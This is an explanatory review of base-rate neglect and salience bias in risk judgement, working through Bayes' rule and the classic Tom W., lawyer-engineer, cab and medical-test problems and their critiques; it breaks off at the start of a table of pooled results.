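# Base-rate neglect and salience bias in everyday risk judgement: how they are measured and how far they carry over to real hazards

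## What are base-rate neglect and salience bias?

Base-rate neglect and salience bias are two errors in judging how likely or how common a danger is. Someone who neglects the base rate focuses on the evidence about one case (a symptom, a witness, a noise downstairs) and gives too little weight to how often the danger occurs. Someone with salience bias gives too much weight to whatever stands out, such as a plane crash on the evening news. Psychologists have studied both since the early 1970s, mostly with short written problems and questionnaires. The two errors can push a judgement in the same direction, since there is usually a dull statistic to neglect alongside a striking case, but a person can make either error without the other.

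### A burglar alarm

Suppose a house is broken into on 1 night in 1,000. Its alarm sounds on 95% of nights with a break-in and on 2% of nights without one, when the wind or the cat sets it off. If the alarm sounds tonight, what is the chance that someone is breaking in?

When the alarm sounds, the probability that a burglar is present is about 4.5%. In 100,000 nights there are 100 break-ins, and the alarm sounds for 95 of them. It also sounds on 2% of the 99,900 nights without a break-in, which adds 1,998 false alarms. A burglar is therefore present on 95 of the 2,093 nights when the alarm sounds. The tempting answer, 95%, is the share of break-ins that set off the alarm, and it leaves out the false alarms.

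Bayes' rule, the theorem that governs how evidence should change a probability, gives the same result without the counting:

P(break-in | alarm) = (0.95 × 0.001) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.999) = 0.00095 / 0.02093 ≈ 0.045

The vertical bar means "given". The rule has a second form, in odds, which is shorter and for many purposes more useful:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds of a break-in are 1 to 999. The likelihood ratio is 47.5 (0.95 / 0.02), meaning the alarm is 47.5 times as probable on a night with a break-in as on a night without one. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives odds of 47.5 to 999, or roughly 1 to 21, which is again a probability of about 4.5%.

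The odds form separates how good the alarm is from how rare burglars are. This alarm is rather good, since it raises the probability of a break-in from 0.1% to 4.5%. But to make a break-in as likely as not, it would need a likelihood ratio of 999. If it still caught 95% of burglars, it would have to give a false alarm on fewer than 1 in 1,000 nights without a break-in. In a house with a break-in on 1 night in 20, the probability of a break-in when the same alarm sounds is 71%.

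This case illustrates most of the field's vocabulary. The 1 in 1,000 is the *base rate*, which is how common the event is in the relevant population (here, nights at this house) before considering any evidence about tonight. The alarm is *individuating information*, or evidence about the particular case. The psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel (1977), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, called this an "indicator". The 4.5% is the *posterior probability*, the probability of the event after taking the evidence into account. When the evidence is a positive medical test, doctors call this number the *positive predictive value*, the share of people with a positive result who have the condition. Counts from one population that preserve the base rate, like the tally of 100,000 nights, are *natural frequencies*.

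*Base-rate neglect* means giving the base rate less weight than Bayes' rule requires. It comes in degrees, and taking logarithms of the odds form gives a way to measure them:

log posterior odds = w × log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

The coefficient w is the *base-rate weight*. At w = 1 the judgement is Bayesian and the answer to the alarm problem is 4.5%. At w = 0, complete neglect, the answer is 98%, because the person treats burglary and no burglary as equally likely to begin with. Partial neglect can also cause a large error, since the answer at w = 0.5 is 60%. Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, found a small but nonzero effect of the base rate. When they changed the stated share of engineers in a group from 30% to 70%, the average judged probability that a described man was an engineer rose from 50% to 55%.

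The tempting answer of 95% comes from a slightly different error, the *inverse fallacy*, in which a person mistakes the probability of an alarm given a break-in for the probability of a break-in given an alarm. Complete neglect of the base rate gives 98% here, which is so close to 95% that an experimenter can't tell from the answer alone which error a person made. The two errors would be easier to tell apart with a worse alarm. If it sounded on half of all quiet nights, complete neglect would give about 66%, while the inverse fallacy would still give 95%.

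Many real decisions have the same structure as the alarm example. One of Bar-Hillel's examples is the psychologist David Lykken's warning about companies that give all their employees lie detector tests. If few employees have stolen anything, even a highly accurate test is very likely to flag honest people.

### Salience, vividness and availability

In *Salience*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2022) define a salient thing as one that draws attention automatically, whatever the person is trying to do. They trace salience to contrast with the surroundings (a red jacket among black tuxedos), surprise, and prominence, as when an object sits in the middle of the visual field or a company advertises a product everywhere.

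*Salience bias* is giving something more weight in a judgement than it deserves because it caught the eye. Noticing something striking, such as a barking dog, is useful and is not itself a bias. In Bordalo and colleagues' formal model, the value of an option is a weighted sum of its attributes, and salience raises the weight on one attribute above its proper level while lowering the weights on less salient ones. For a gamble, the proper weights are the probabilities of the outcomes. A person whose attention is fixed on one outcome therefore chooses as if it were more probable than it is, whatever probability they would state if asked.

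*Vividness* is how concrete, emotional or easily pictured the details of a message are. Experimenters vary it by, for example, adding a photograph or telling one person's story instead of giving a statistic. Vividness is one possible source of salience, but a plain number can also be salient if it is ten times what everyone expected. Most researchers use a definition from the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross, quoted in *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016), which describes vivid information as "likely to attract and hold our attention". This definition already includes part of the effect that researchers might want to test.

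Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed that people judge how frequent or probable something is by how easily instances come to mind. Their paper, *Availability*, introduced this rule of thumb, which is called the *availability heuristic*. They thought it was sensible on the whole, since common things are usually easier to recall than rare ones. It misleads when something besides frequency makes instances easy to recall. McKenzie's survey of judgement research in the *Handbook of Cognition* gives salience as an example.

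That suggests that people remember a hazard because it caught their attention, and then judge it common because they remember it. Either step can fail. People notice a car alarm in the street but have forgotten it a week later. Neighbours can recall a murder on their quiet road thirty years ago in detail without thinking that murders are common there, and they remember it partly because it was the only one.

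The experimental evidence for these breaks is more indirect than the examples. In *Vividness Can Undermine or Enhance Message Processing*, Smith and Shaffer gave 45 students a text on the dangers of smoking, drinking and gaining weight. A plain version stated that alcohol slows reactions and so makes accidents more likely. A colourful version said that alcohol slows reactions "to a snail's pace". Readers rated it more vivid than the plain text (7.9 against 6.4 on a nine-point scale) but remembered no more of its arguments (4.18 on average against 4.17). Another version, with "bloody, bone-crushing accidents", was rated about as vivid as the first colourful one, but its readers remembered 6.46 arguments. So colourful language helped memory only when it illustrated the point. However, Smith and Shaffer did not directly measure attention, only how vivid readers found the text. On the second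 link, Blondé and Girandola describe an experiment in which photographs changed both people's recall and their conclusions, but the change in recall did not account for the change in conclusions. That experiment was about persuasion and did not measure estimates of frequency.

Salience and availability are not always separated this clearly. Bordalo and colleagues count things that are easy to recall as prominent, and therefore salient, so their definition of salience includes much of availability. That may be harmless in a model of consumer choice, but when the question is why people misjudge a hazard, it obscures the link between salience and ease of recall, which is the step most worth checking.

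### Four things called risk judgement

A researcher could ask the householder in bed with the alarm ringing how likely it is that someone is breaking in now. The answer is a *probability in one case*, and Bayes' rule applies to it directly. The researcher could also ask how many homes in the town burglars enter each year. The answer is a *risk frequency judgement*, an estimate of how many people a hazard harms in a given period. A third question is how *worried* the householder is, or how risky the neighbourhood feels. The researcher could instead observe whether the householder takes *protective action*, such as getting up to check or buying a better lock in the morning.

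People who write about risk often treat these four as the same thing, but they can differ without anyone making a mistake. Bar-Hillel repeats a statistic from Rhode Island, where in 1957 more pedestrians died crossing an intersection with the signal than against it. A person who knows this has a correct belief about frequencies, but that belief would be a bad reason to start crossing on red, because the number of deaths depends on how many people cross each way as well as how dangerous each way is.

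How much people worry and what they do depend on the stakes as well as the probability. If there is a 4.5% chance that the alarm is real, the odds are about 21 to 1 that it is false. The householder should still get up if failing to respond to a real burglar is more than 21 times as bad as a needless trip downstairs, even while believing that almost certainly nobody is there. An observer who saw only the trip downstairs might wrongly conclude that the householder had neglected the base rate. Similarly, Bordalo and colleagues suggest that salience can explain why people avoid risk after a hurricane or an earthquake and take more risk as the memory fades. This claim is about behaviour, and people's estimates of the chance of another hurricane would have to be measured separately.

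### Two standards of error

Researchers can only call a judgement mistaken by comparing it with a standard. In studies of base-rate neglect the standard is usually Bayes' rule, and in studies of judged death rates it is recorded frequencies, so a person can do well by one standard and badly by the other.

If a householder believes that burglars come on 1 night in 20 and, on hearing the alarm, puts the chance of a break-in at 71%, the estimate follows correctly from that belief by Bayes' rule. It is still far from the truth, because the initial belief was fifty times too high. Bayes' rule checks only whether a person's beliefs are consistent with one another. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) themselves pointed out that, outside random sampling, probability theory only constrains how one judgement relates to another and does not determine the probability of an uncertain event.

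An experimenter can detect base-rate neglect without knowing how strong the evidence is, by comparing judgements based on the same evidence but different base rates. Suppose two households own identical alarms, but break-ins happen on 1 night in 1,000 at the first house and 1 night in 100 at the second. When the alarms sound, the odds of a break-in should be about ten times as high at the second house. This holds however good or bad the alarms are, because the likelihood ratio is the same in both houses and cancels. Kahneman and Tversky used this method in their problem about lawyers and engineers.

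But a base rate depends on the population it is taken from, and McKenzie reports that the psychologists Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth argued there is no generally accepted way to choose that population. The householder could use all nights at this house, all nights on this street, or windy nights when the family is known to be away. This difficulty is always present outside the laboratory. In a written problem the experimenter supplies one number, though participants may still wonder whether it is the right one.

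Researchers can compare people's risk estimates with recorded frequencies. Many people say that homicide kills more people than diabetes, for example, and death records show that they are wrong. But records depend on what officials count and how they classify it, and a national total can be a poor guide to one person's risk. The comparison also shows how large an error is, but not what caused it. Someone may overestimate murders because murders come easily to mind, or because they read a bad statistic.

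### From Edwards to Kahneman and Tversky

The first psychologists to test people against Bayes' rule thought they had found the opposite of base-rate neglect. Ward Edwards, who built up this research at the University of Michigan, used bags of poker chips. Lejarraga and Hertwig (2021), in *How Experimental Methods Shaped Views on Human Competence and Rationality*, describe the standard task. One bag holds 70 red chips and 30 blue, another holds 30 red and 70 blue, and a coin toss decides which bag is used. The participant sees twelve chips from that bag, one at a time, and after each chip gives a new probability that the bag is the mostly red one.

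Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, found that people revised their beliefs in the right direction but not far enough, whatever prior probabilities they were given. Changing one's belief less than the evidence warrants is called *conservatism*. Two years later, in *Conservatism in human information processing*, Edwards estimated that people need two to five observations to change their beliefs as much as one observation should. If eight of the twelve chips are red, Bayes' rule gives a 97% chance that the bag is the mostly red one. On Edwards's estimate, a typical person would put the chance between 66% and 84%.

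Edwards found this fairly encouraging, since opinions at least changed in an orderly way, roughly in proportion to what Bayes' rule required. Cameron Peterson and Lee Roy Beach took a similar view in 1967, when they reviewed more than 160 experiments and concluded that probability theory was a good starting point for a psychology of inference.

Amos Tversky learned of this work as a postdoctoral fellow in Edwards's laboratory and then took a post at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, where Daniel Kahneman invited him to present it to a seminar. Kahneman did not believe it. He later recalled, "I knew I was a lousy intuitive statistician," and he saw no reason to think other people were better. By 1972 the two had written that man "is not Bayesian at all". Their 1973 papers described base-rate neglect and the availability heuristic.

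They had changed the method along with the conclusion. Their participants read a description and gave one answer, rather than watching chips come out of a bag. Lejarraga and Hertwig reviewed 604 experiments and found that such written problems dominated the field after 1974. They argue that removing the chance to learn is a large part of why people came to look so much worse. The argument is serious, but a history of methods cannot by itself show how the same people would have done on both kinds of task.

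Another possible explanation is noise. Careless or random answers drift towards the middle of the scale. This drift looks like conservatism in the poker-chip example, where the right answer is 97%, and like base-rate neglect in the alarm problem, where the right answer is 4.5%.

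## Which word problems test for base-rate neglect, and are their answers right?

Much of the evidence for base-rate neglect comes from four word problems about a student called Tom W., a pool of lawyers and engineers, a hit-and-run accident involving a taxi, and a positive medical test. In each problem, participants have some evidence about a single case and a base rate, which the experimenter states or they already roughly know. Participants who disagree with the researchers' answer are wrong only if that answer is right, and critics have disputed the researchers' answers on several grounds, most of all in the taxi problem.

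### Tom W.

Kahneman and Tversky wanted to show that people predict by *representativeness*, which means judging how likely someone is to belong to a category by how closely the person resembles its typical member. They wrote a sketch of a graduate student, Tom W., who is intelligent but not very creative, likes neat systems, makes corny puns and has little sympathy for other people. They asked three groups about nine fields of study. The first group, 69 people who never saw the sketch, guessed what share of American first-year graduate students were in each field. The second group, 65 people, ranked the fields by how similar Tom was to the typical student in each. The third group, 114 psychology graduate students, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying each one.

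The psychology students' ranking correlated almost perfectly with the ranking by similarity (0.97) and negatively with the base rates (−0.65). More than 95% of them thought Tom was more likely to be in computer science than in humanities or education, even though the people who guessed the shares had put 20% of students in humanities and education and only 7% in computer science.

On its own this proves little. The odds favour humanities and education over computer science by 20 to 7, or about 3 to 1, so if a sketch like Tom's were three times as common among computer science students, the two fields would be equally likely. Many readers might think the sketch is at least that strong as evidence. But Kahneman and Tversky had told the psychology students that it came from projective tests, such as inkblots, taken in Tom's last year of high school, and the students thought poorly of such tests.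 They estimated that predictions based on them would pick the right field 23% of the time. By the base-rate group's estimates, someone who ignored the tests and always guessed humanities and education would be right 20% of the time.

In a follow-up, Kahneman and Tversky tested whether people rely more on base rates when they trust the evidence less. Participants read sketches of five ninth-grade boys who had since become graduate students, and ranked the fields each might be studying. The researchers told some participants that students like themselves got the field right in 55% of such cases, and told others 27%. The lower figure made people less confident in their first choices (56% on average, against 70%), but it hardly brought their rankings closer to the base rates. The average correlation with the base rates was 0.16, against 0.13 in the other group. When participants then ranked the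 fields for a boy called Don, about whom they knew only that he had been in the study and was now a graduate student, the correlation was 0.74.

### Lawyers and engineers

Nobody could calculate the right answer for Tom W., because nobody knew how strong his sketch was as evidence. The lawyer-engineer problem avoids this difficulty by giving two groups the same descriptions but different base rates. Kahneman and Tversky told 85 people that psychologists had interviewed 30 engineers and 70 lawyers and written a short description of each, and that the five descriptions on the form were drawn at random from those hundred. They told another 86 people the same story, but with 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both groups judged how likely it was that each man was an engineer, with a bonus for estimates close to those of an expert panel. One of the men was Jack, a careful, conservative father of four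 who takes no interest in politics and spends his free time on carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

Nobody knows how much more common men like Jack are among engineers than among lawyers, but this likelihood ratio, R, cancels when one group's odds are divided by the other's, as with the two identical burglar alarms. The odds that Jack is an engineer should be (70/30) × R in the group with 70 engineers in its pool and (30/70) × R in the group with 30. The odds should therefore be (70/30) / (30/70) = 49/9, or about 5.44, times as high in the group with more engineers. If people with 30 engineers in their pool put the probability at 50%, people with 70 should put it at about 84%. If people with 30 put it at 80%, people with 70 should put it at about 96%. This assumes only that the two groups interpret the descriptions alike on average.

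They came nowhere near this. The averages of 50% and 55% correspond to odds that differ by a factor of roughly 1.2. The effect was too large to be due to chance, but for each of the five descriptions the answers were closer to total neglect of the base rate than to Bayes' rule.

The most telling description was of Dick, who is 30, married without children, able, motivated and popular with his colleagues. Kahneman and Tversky wrote it to fit a lawyer and an engineer equally well, so R is 1 and the right answers are 30% in one group and 70% in the other. The median answer was 50% in both groups. Yet when the same people judged a man they knew nothing about, they gave exactly 30% and 70%. So they knew how to use the base rate, but ignored it once they had read a few sentences of worthless information.

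A year later, in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), published in *Science*, Tversky and Kahneman described the result more strongly. They wrote that the two groups had given "essentially the same probability judgments", and did not mention in that sentence the small effect they had found. Koehler (1996), in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, complained that psychologists had been "oversold" on the fallacy. He argued that the studies, including the lawyer-engineer problem, show that people almost always use base rates to some degree. Researchers repeated the lawyer-engineer experiment as recently as 2025.

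### Drawing the descriptions from an urn

The two-pool design does not depend on how strong the evidence is, but it requires that the descriptions were drawn at random from the pool. If someone chose Jack because he sounds like an engineer, the 30/70 split has no bearing on whether he is one. The experimenters had in fact made up the descriptions, so the claim that they were drawn at random was false.

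Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, suggested that participants might not believe, or might not take in, that the person described was drawn at random. Outside the laboratory, people rarely have to guess the profession of someone chosen that way. In their example, someone guessing the profession of a 50-year-old man at the dean's birthday party would be silly to start from the share of each profession among the nation's men, because the dean did not invite guests at random.

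They ran the experiment again with 97 students at the University of Constance, using the descriptions of Jack and Dick and four descriptions of real lawyers and engineers by close friends. About half the students read the usual statement that the descriptions had been selected at random. The others watched an experimenter take ten sheets, three marked E for engineer and seven marked L for lawyer (or the reverse), fold them, drop them into an urn and shake it. Each of these students then drew a sheet and read the description on it while the experimenter kept the letter hidden.

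Students who only read about the sampling gave answers that averaged 9.8 points higher with 70% engineers than with 30%, compared with 17.3 points higher for students who drew the sheets themselves. For the description of Dick, the difference was 1.2 points among those who only read about the sampling and 17.8 among those who drew the sheets. On Gigerenzer and colleagues' scale, where 0 is complete neglect and 1 is Bayes' rule, the two groups averaged 0.35 and 0.63 respectively.

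That is a large change, though it leaves a good deal of neglect. Students who had watched three E's and seven L's go into the urn still put Dick at 56% on average, when the right answer is 30%. It is also hard to know what made the difference. Drawing from an urn makes the sampling believable, but it also puts the base rate in front of the student just before each judgement, and Gigerenzer and colleagues expected it to work partly by directing attention. The students with urns took part one at a time, too, while the readers sat in small groups. (The drawing was itself a trick. To make sure everyone judged the same six men, the experimenters had put the same description on all ten sheets in each urn, and no one noticed.)

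The students' accounts of their own reasoning suggest a strategy between ignoring the base rate and applying Bayes' rule. About 41% in each condition said they looked at the description first and used the base rate only if the description didn't settle the answer. If many people reason this way, base rates should affect their answers least when the descriptions are most stereotyped.

Another reason stereotyped descriptions produce small effects is arithmetical. Suppose 70% of engineers and 40% of lawyers fit a description. Bayes' rule then gives 80% with the engineer-heavy pool and 43% with the other, a gap of 37 points. For an extreme description that fits 95% of engineers and 3% of lawyers, the correct answers are 99% and 93%, so even a perfect reasoner shows a gap of only 6 points. Gigerenzer and colleagues think this explains why their readers showed twice the effect that Kahneman and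 Tversky had found. They may well be right, but it can't explain the original answers about Dick, which were at 50% and had plenty of room to differ.

Results for Dick vary a lot from study to study, possibly because of the order in which participants read the descriptions. Ginosar and Trope, who gave each participant a single description, found that the base rate had a large effect on judgements of Dick. Gigerenzer and colleagues suspect that people who have just read about Jack's carpentry keep looking for clues in hobbies and character, while people who read about Dick first have not yet formed that habit. The difference in their own data was in that direction but was not statistically significant, and only four students in each condition had read about Dick first.

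They also tried a task in which random sampling seemed more natural. Participants judged how likely a German football team was to have won a randomly chosen match, given the half-time score and how many of its 34 games the team had won that season. Their judgements were indistinguishable from those of a Bayesian.

### The cab problem

The best-known problem uses a witness instead of a personality sketch. In Tversky and Kahneman's (1981) version, from *Evidential Impact of Base Rates*, a cab is involved in a hit-and-run accident at night. In the city, 85% of cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness says the cab was Blue. The court tests the witness under the conditions of that night and finds that he identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time. Participants then estimate how likely it is that the cab was Blue.

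If the witness saw 100 cabs, 15 Blue and 85 Green, he would correctly call 12 of the Blue cabs Blue and wrongly call 17 of the Green cabs Blue. Of his 29 reports of a Blue cab, 12 would be right, or 41%. So despite his testimony, the cab was more likely Green. Most people find this hard to accept, and the typical answer is 80%.

Participants understood what the base rate meant. When Tversky and Kahneman left out the witness, almost everyone answered 15%. When they said only that a witness had identified the colour, and asked how likely it was that he had said Blue, the typical answer was again 15%. The correct figure is 29%, because a witness who sometimes mistakes Green cabs for Blue will report more Blue cabs than there are.

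Bar-Hillel tried to find out what makes people discard the base rate. Most of her participants had good reason to try, because they met the problems in their entrance exams for the Hebrew University. Of 52 people who answered the basic cab problem (with the colours switched), 36% said 80% and only about one in ten came near 41%. She and other researchers also changed the order of the facts, asked for the chance that the witness was wrong, had the witness name the larger company, and replaced the numbers with phrases like "most of the cabs". Typical answers were still based on the witness alone, even when the witness was right only half the time, which made the testimony as uninformative as the description of Dick.

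People may neglect the base rate because they assume that a witness who is right 80% of the time must have an 80% chance of being right this time. Bar-Hillel therefore wrote a problem with no witness. In it, 80% of adults aged 25 to 35 are married, and the suicide rate in this age group is three times as high for single people as for married people. The problem asks how many of 100 suicides in the group were single people. The odds are 20/80 × 3, or 3 to 4, so the answer is about 43. The most common answer was 75, which is what you get from a ratio of three to one if you forget that there are many more married people. About 600 people each saw one of 14 variations, and the results were much the same.

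People can combine uncertain facts, often by averaging them, but they leave the base rate out of the average. Bar-Hillel added a second witness to the cab problem, who was right 70% of the time and contradicted the first. Nearly everyone then answered between 50% and 60%, roughly midway between the probabilities implied by each witness. When both witnesses named the smaller company, 24 of 29 people said 75%, the average of the witnesses' accuracy rates of 70% and 80%. This is an odd answer even for someone who ignores the base rate. If the witnesses' errors are independent, their agreement should make each report more credible, so the chance would be about 90% without the base rate and 62% with it.

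### Bar-Hillel's explanation

Bar-Hillel argues that people ignore base rates because they think they should. On this account, people rank information by how relevant it seems, judge by the most relevant item, and combine items only when they seem equally relevant. Facts about the particular case seem more relevant than facts about a population, and facts that suggest a cause seem more relevant than "mere statistics". An experiment by Lyon and Slovic, which she describes, gives some direct support. Participants read a reasoned argument for each of three positions: that only the base rate mattered, that only the witness mattered, and that both did. Half chose the witness alone, even though they had read the correct argument.

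If she is right, people should use the base rate when the two kinds of information seem equally relevant. Bar-Hillel tested this in two ways. In one problem, a pumping station has two motors, one of which has caused 85% of past breakdowns. A testing device that is right 80% of the time indicates that the other motor is at fault. The base rate here is a fact about each motor, as a criminal record is a fact about a suspect. The median answer was 40%, almost exactly right. In another problem, she made the witness's evidence seem less relevant. The injured pedestrian saw no colour but heard an intercom, and 80% of the smaller company's cabs have intercoms, against 20% of the larger company's. The median was 48%. Tversky and Kahneman found a similar effect when they stated the base rate as a share of accidents instead of a share of cabs, which brought the median down to 60%.

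The close match to Bayes' rule in the motor problem was partly luck. Four other stories with the same structure gave medians of 38%, 60%, 68% and 75%, and in three of the five stories 80% was the most common answer. Individual answers also varied widely, so a median near 41% does not mean that many people arrived at that figure by reasoning. Bar-Hillel admits that she has no theory of what makes information seem relevant. Her participants never rated relevance, so her account may end up labelling as relevant whatever information people use.

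One of her problems makes the account more plausible, because both facts in it are base rates. In the problem, about 80% of adults say they dream and 20% say they never do, and in close to 70% of married couples either both spouses dream or neither does. Mrs. X does not dream. What is the chance that her husband doesn't either? The right answer is 20%. If people married without regard to dreaming, both spouses would be dreamers in 64% of couples and non-dreamers in 4%, for a total of 68%, so spouses match no more often than chance would produce and knowing about Mrs. X doesn't help. The typical answer was 70%. People seem to have read the 70% as a sign that like marries like, and to have favoured it over the 20% because it appeared to explain something.

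### The medical test problem

In 1978 Casscells and two colleagues gave a much shorter problem to 60 students and doctors at Harvard Medical School. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test for it has a false positive rate of 5%. What is the chance that someone with a positive result has the disease, if you know nothing about the person's symptoms? Tversky and Kahneman report that almost half answered 95%. The average answer was 56%, and 11 of the 60 gave the correct answer, 2%.

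Among 1,000 people, one has the disease and about 50 of the healthy ones test positive anyway, so a positive result is right about 1 time in 51, or 2%. This assumes that the test catches every case, which the problem does not state. The omission is sloppy, but the popular answer is still wrong, because a test that misses some cases gives an even lower figure. If the test caught only half the cases, a positive result would be right about 1% of the time.

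As with the burglar alarm, the 95% answer could come from complete neglect of the base rate or from the inverse fallacy. In 1982, the physician David Eddy posed a similar problem about breast cancer that did state how often the test detects the disease. Most of the doctors he asked gave answers close to that rate. Later researchers rewrote such problems with counts of people instead of percentages.

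### What "right 80% of the time" means

In *A Misuse of Bayes's Theorem*, the philosopher Michael Levin (1999) argues that the experimenters are the ones who get the cab problem wrong. When we say a witness is right 80% of the time, he argues, we ordinarily mean that what the witness says is true 80% of the time. If so, the 80% given in the problem is already the answer. He compares the witness to a marksman who hits the bullseye with 55% of his shots. Nobody would lower that figure on learning that the rest of his regiment shoots badly.

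This is a fair description of how people talk, and some participants may well have read the problem this way. The medical problem is easy to misread in a similar way. Someone who takes "a false positive rate of 5%" to mean that 5% of positive results are false will answer 95%, which is correct under that reading.

But Levin's reading does not fit the cab problem as Tversky and Kahneman wrote it. They say that the witness correctly identified *each* colour 80% of the time. If this meant that he is right 80% of the time whichever colour he names, then 80% of the cabs he calls Blue would be Blue, and so would 20% of the cabs he calls Green. Between 20% and 80% of all the cabs he sees would then have to be Blue, however often he names each colour. Only 15% of this city's cabs are Blue, so no witness could have such a record there.

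Bar-Hillel points out in a footnote that the two readings agree only if the court showed the witness equal numbers of Blue and Green cabs. The share of each colour that a witness recognises stays the same whatever the mix of cabs, Bar-Hillel adds, while the share of his reports that are true changes with the mix. For this reason, researchers describe the performance of a witness or a test separately for each kind of case.

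### Does the witness know the base rate?

In 1983, Michael Birnbaum questioned whether even that feature stays constant. His argument, which McKenzie summarises, uses signal detection theory, a model of how people tell a faint signal from noise. At night some Green cabs look bluish and some Blue cabs look greenish, so a witness must decide, perhaps unconsciously, how blue a cab has to look before he calls it Blue. If the court shows him equal numbers of each, he does best with a cut-off in the middle, and he gets 80% of each colour right. But if he knows that most cabs in the city are Green and wants to be right as often as possible, he should call a cab Blue only when it looks very blue.

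A witness this cautious misses many Blue cabs but hardly ever calls a Green one Blue. The simplest version of the model assumes that his impressions of the two colours follow bell curves of equal width. He then says "Blue" for about 43% of Blue cabs and 3% of Green ones. Out of 100 cabs, he correctly reports 6.4 as Blue and wrongly reports 2.6, so the chance that the cab was Blue rises to 71%. McKenzie gives the figure from Birnbaum's analysis as 82%, almost exactly what participants typically say. Regardless of the exact figure, if the witness has already allowed for the base rate, a juror who applies the court's 80% and then allows for the base rate again counts it twice.

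This is a good criticism of the official answer, because the problem does not specify what mixture of cabs the court used. The court tested the witness "under the same circumstances" as the accident, which could include the usual traffic, but that reading relies heavily on a vague phrase. The 41% is correct only if the witness would still recognise 80% of the cabs of each colour in the city's real mixture.

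Birnbaum's argument is much less convincing as a defence of the participants, and McKenzie notes that Birnbaum did not need to claim that they reasoned this way. In one standard variation, the witness names the *larger* company's colour. The ordinary calculation then gives 96%, and the simple model with a cautious witness gives about 90%, but people still say 80%. People who give the same answer whichever company the witness names are unlikely to be reasoning about his cut-off. Birnbaum's argument also does not apply to the suicide problem, because nobody in it has to identify anything.

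### Which cabs count?

The philosopher L. J. Cohen attacked the whole line of research in 1981. His broadest claim was that a rule of reasoning is justified by its agreement with human intuition, so experiments cannot show that intuition itself is irrational. At most they show that participants lack training or that experimenters have applied the wrong rule. McKenzie reports that most psychologists were unmoved. Cohen's narrower complaint about the cab problem is harder to dismiss. Levin, who finds Cohen's reasons "somewhat obscure", summarises part of the complaint as being that the experimenters had ignored the need for a narrower reference class, the population from which one takes the base rate.

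The share of Blue cabs may be different among cabs that work at night or use that street. A correspondent quoted in the blog post *Implicit assumptions in the Tversky/Kahneman example of the blue and green taxicabs* suggests that the two companies' cabs may also differ in accident risk. The relevant base rate is the share of such accidents that involve a Blue cab, and 15% is right only if cabs of both colours are equally likely to have one.

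This makes the official answer less certain, but 80% would be correct only if Blue and Green cabs were equally likely culprits before the witness spoke. Since there are 85 Green cabs for every 15 Blue ones, each Blue cab would have to be about 5.7 times as likely as a Green one to be in such an accident. Nothing in the story suggests this. A juror who merely suspects that the city-wide figure is a little off should adjust it. Bar-Hillel sensibly holds that a juror who knows the share of Blue cabs in the part of town where the accident happened should use that instead of the city's, but that one who has only an estimate of it should still give the city's share some weight.

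There is also evidence in participants' answers against the idea that they rejected the city's cabs as the wrong class. They answered 15% when there was no witness, so they were willing to use that class when they had nothing else. But the objection fits well with the finding that people gave the base rate more weight when Tversky and Kahneman stated it as a share of accidents, which is closer to the figure a juror needs. Tversky and Kahneman treat the same answer as correct for both versions because they assume that cabs of both colours carry the same risk in the original story. A participant who doubted this assumption would have a good reason to treat the two versions differently.

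In the lawyer-engineer problem, the experimenters tell participants that the description was drawn at random from a pool of 100 men, so a participant who believes them has only one reference class to use.

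## How strong is base-rate neglect?

The typical answer to the cab problem ignores the base rate completely, and the typical answers about Jack come close to that. Both come from single stories with unusual numbers in them, and a gap of ten percentage points can be a large error in one problem and a small one in another. To compare problems, or people, researchers need a measure that does not depend on the numbers in the story. Many use one that goes back to the economist David Grether (1980), which adds a second weight to the equation for the burglar alarm:

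log posterior odds = c × log likelihood ratio + w × log prior odds

Here w is the base-rate weight, as before, and c is an *evidence weight*. Both are 1 for a Bayesian. A w below 1 is base-rate neglect, and a c below 1 is conservatism, which means treating the evidence as weaker than it is. Values above 1 are the opposite errors.

Grether's participants saw six draws from one of two containers and guessed which container the draws came from. The first container had a prior probability of 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3, depending on the condition, and some participants earned a bonus for guessing right. Because participants picked a container rather than stating a probability, the sizes of Grether's coefficients are hard to interpret. Experiments that ask for probabilities avoid this problem.

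### Neglect and conservatism together

A person can show both base-rate neglect and conservatism, because the equation has separate weights for the base rate and the new evidence, and both can be below 1. The two biases can seem incompatible because neglecting the base rate looks like jumping to a conclusion, while conservatism looks like refusing to change one's mind. Kahneman doubted Edwards's results on conservatism partly because people seem to jump to conclusions all the time.

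In the cab problem, someone with c = 0.7 and w = 0.6 overestimates the probability that the witness is right when the witness says Blue, and underestimates it when the witness says Green. If the witness says Blue, the likelihood ratio is 4 and the prior odds of a Blue cab are 15 to 85. In natural logarithms, the evidence contributes 0.7 × 1.39 = 0.97 and the base rate contributes 0.6 × (−1.73) = −1.04. The sum is −0.07, which gives a probability of 48%, while the correct answer is 41%. If the witness says Green, the evidence and the base rate both favour Green, so the sum is 2.01 and the person answers 88%, while the correct answer is 96%.

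Experimenters cannot work out both weights from a single answer, because it gives one equation with two unknowns. A person with c = 1 and w = 0.84 would also put the chance of a Blue cab at 48%. Experimenters can measure c alone by making the two possibilities equally likely beforehand, so that the log prior odds are zero and w drops out. They can measure w alone by presenting evidence that favours neither possibility.

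In one set of problems, Griffin and Tversky (1992) asked participants how likely it was that a sample of ten came from source A, which produced a certain result 60% of the time, rather than source B, which produced it 40% of the time. Participants knew beforehand that there was a 90% chance the source was A. When the result turned up five times out of ten, either source was equally likely to produce that sample, so the answer should have stayed at 90%. The median answer was 60%, which corresponds to a base-rate weight of only 0.18.

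When the result turned up six times, which favours A, the median answer was 70%, and with seven it was 85%. The right answers are 95% and 98%. People should have started at 90%, so after seeing evidence for A they were less sure of it than they should have been before seeing any. The economists Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin call this the "moderation effect". It happens whenever underweighting the prior lowers a person's estimate by more than the new evidence raises it.

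### What the chip experiments add up to

Sixteen papers contain enough detail to pool their results on problems with two mirror-image bags like Edwards's, in which participants see the whole sample before they answer. A smaller group of papers asked for a new probability after every draw. The average weights are:

| How participants saw the evidence | Evidence weight (c) | Base-rate weight (w) |
|---|---|---|
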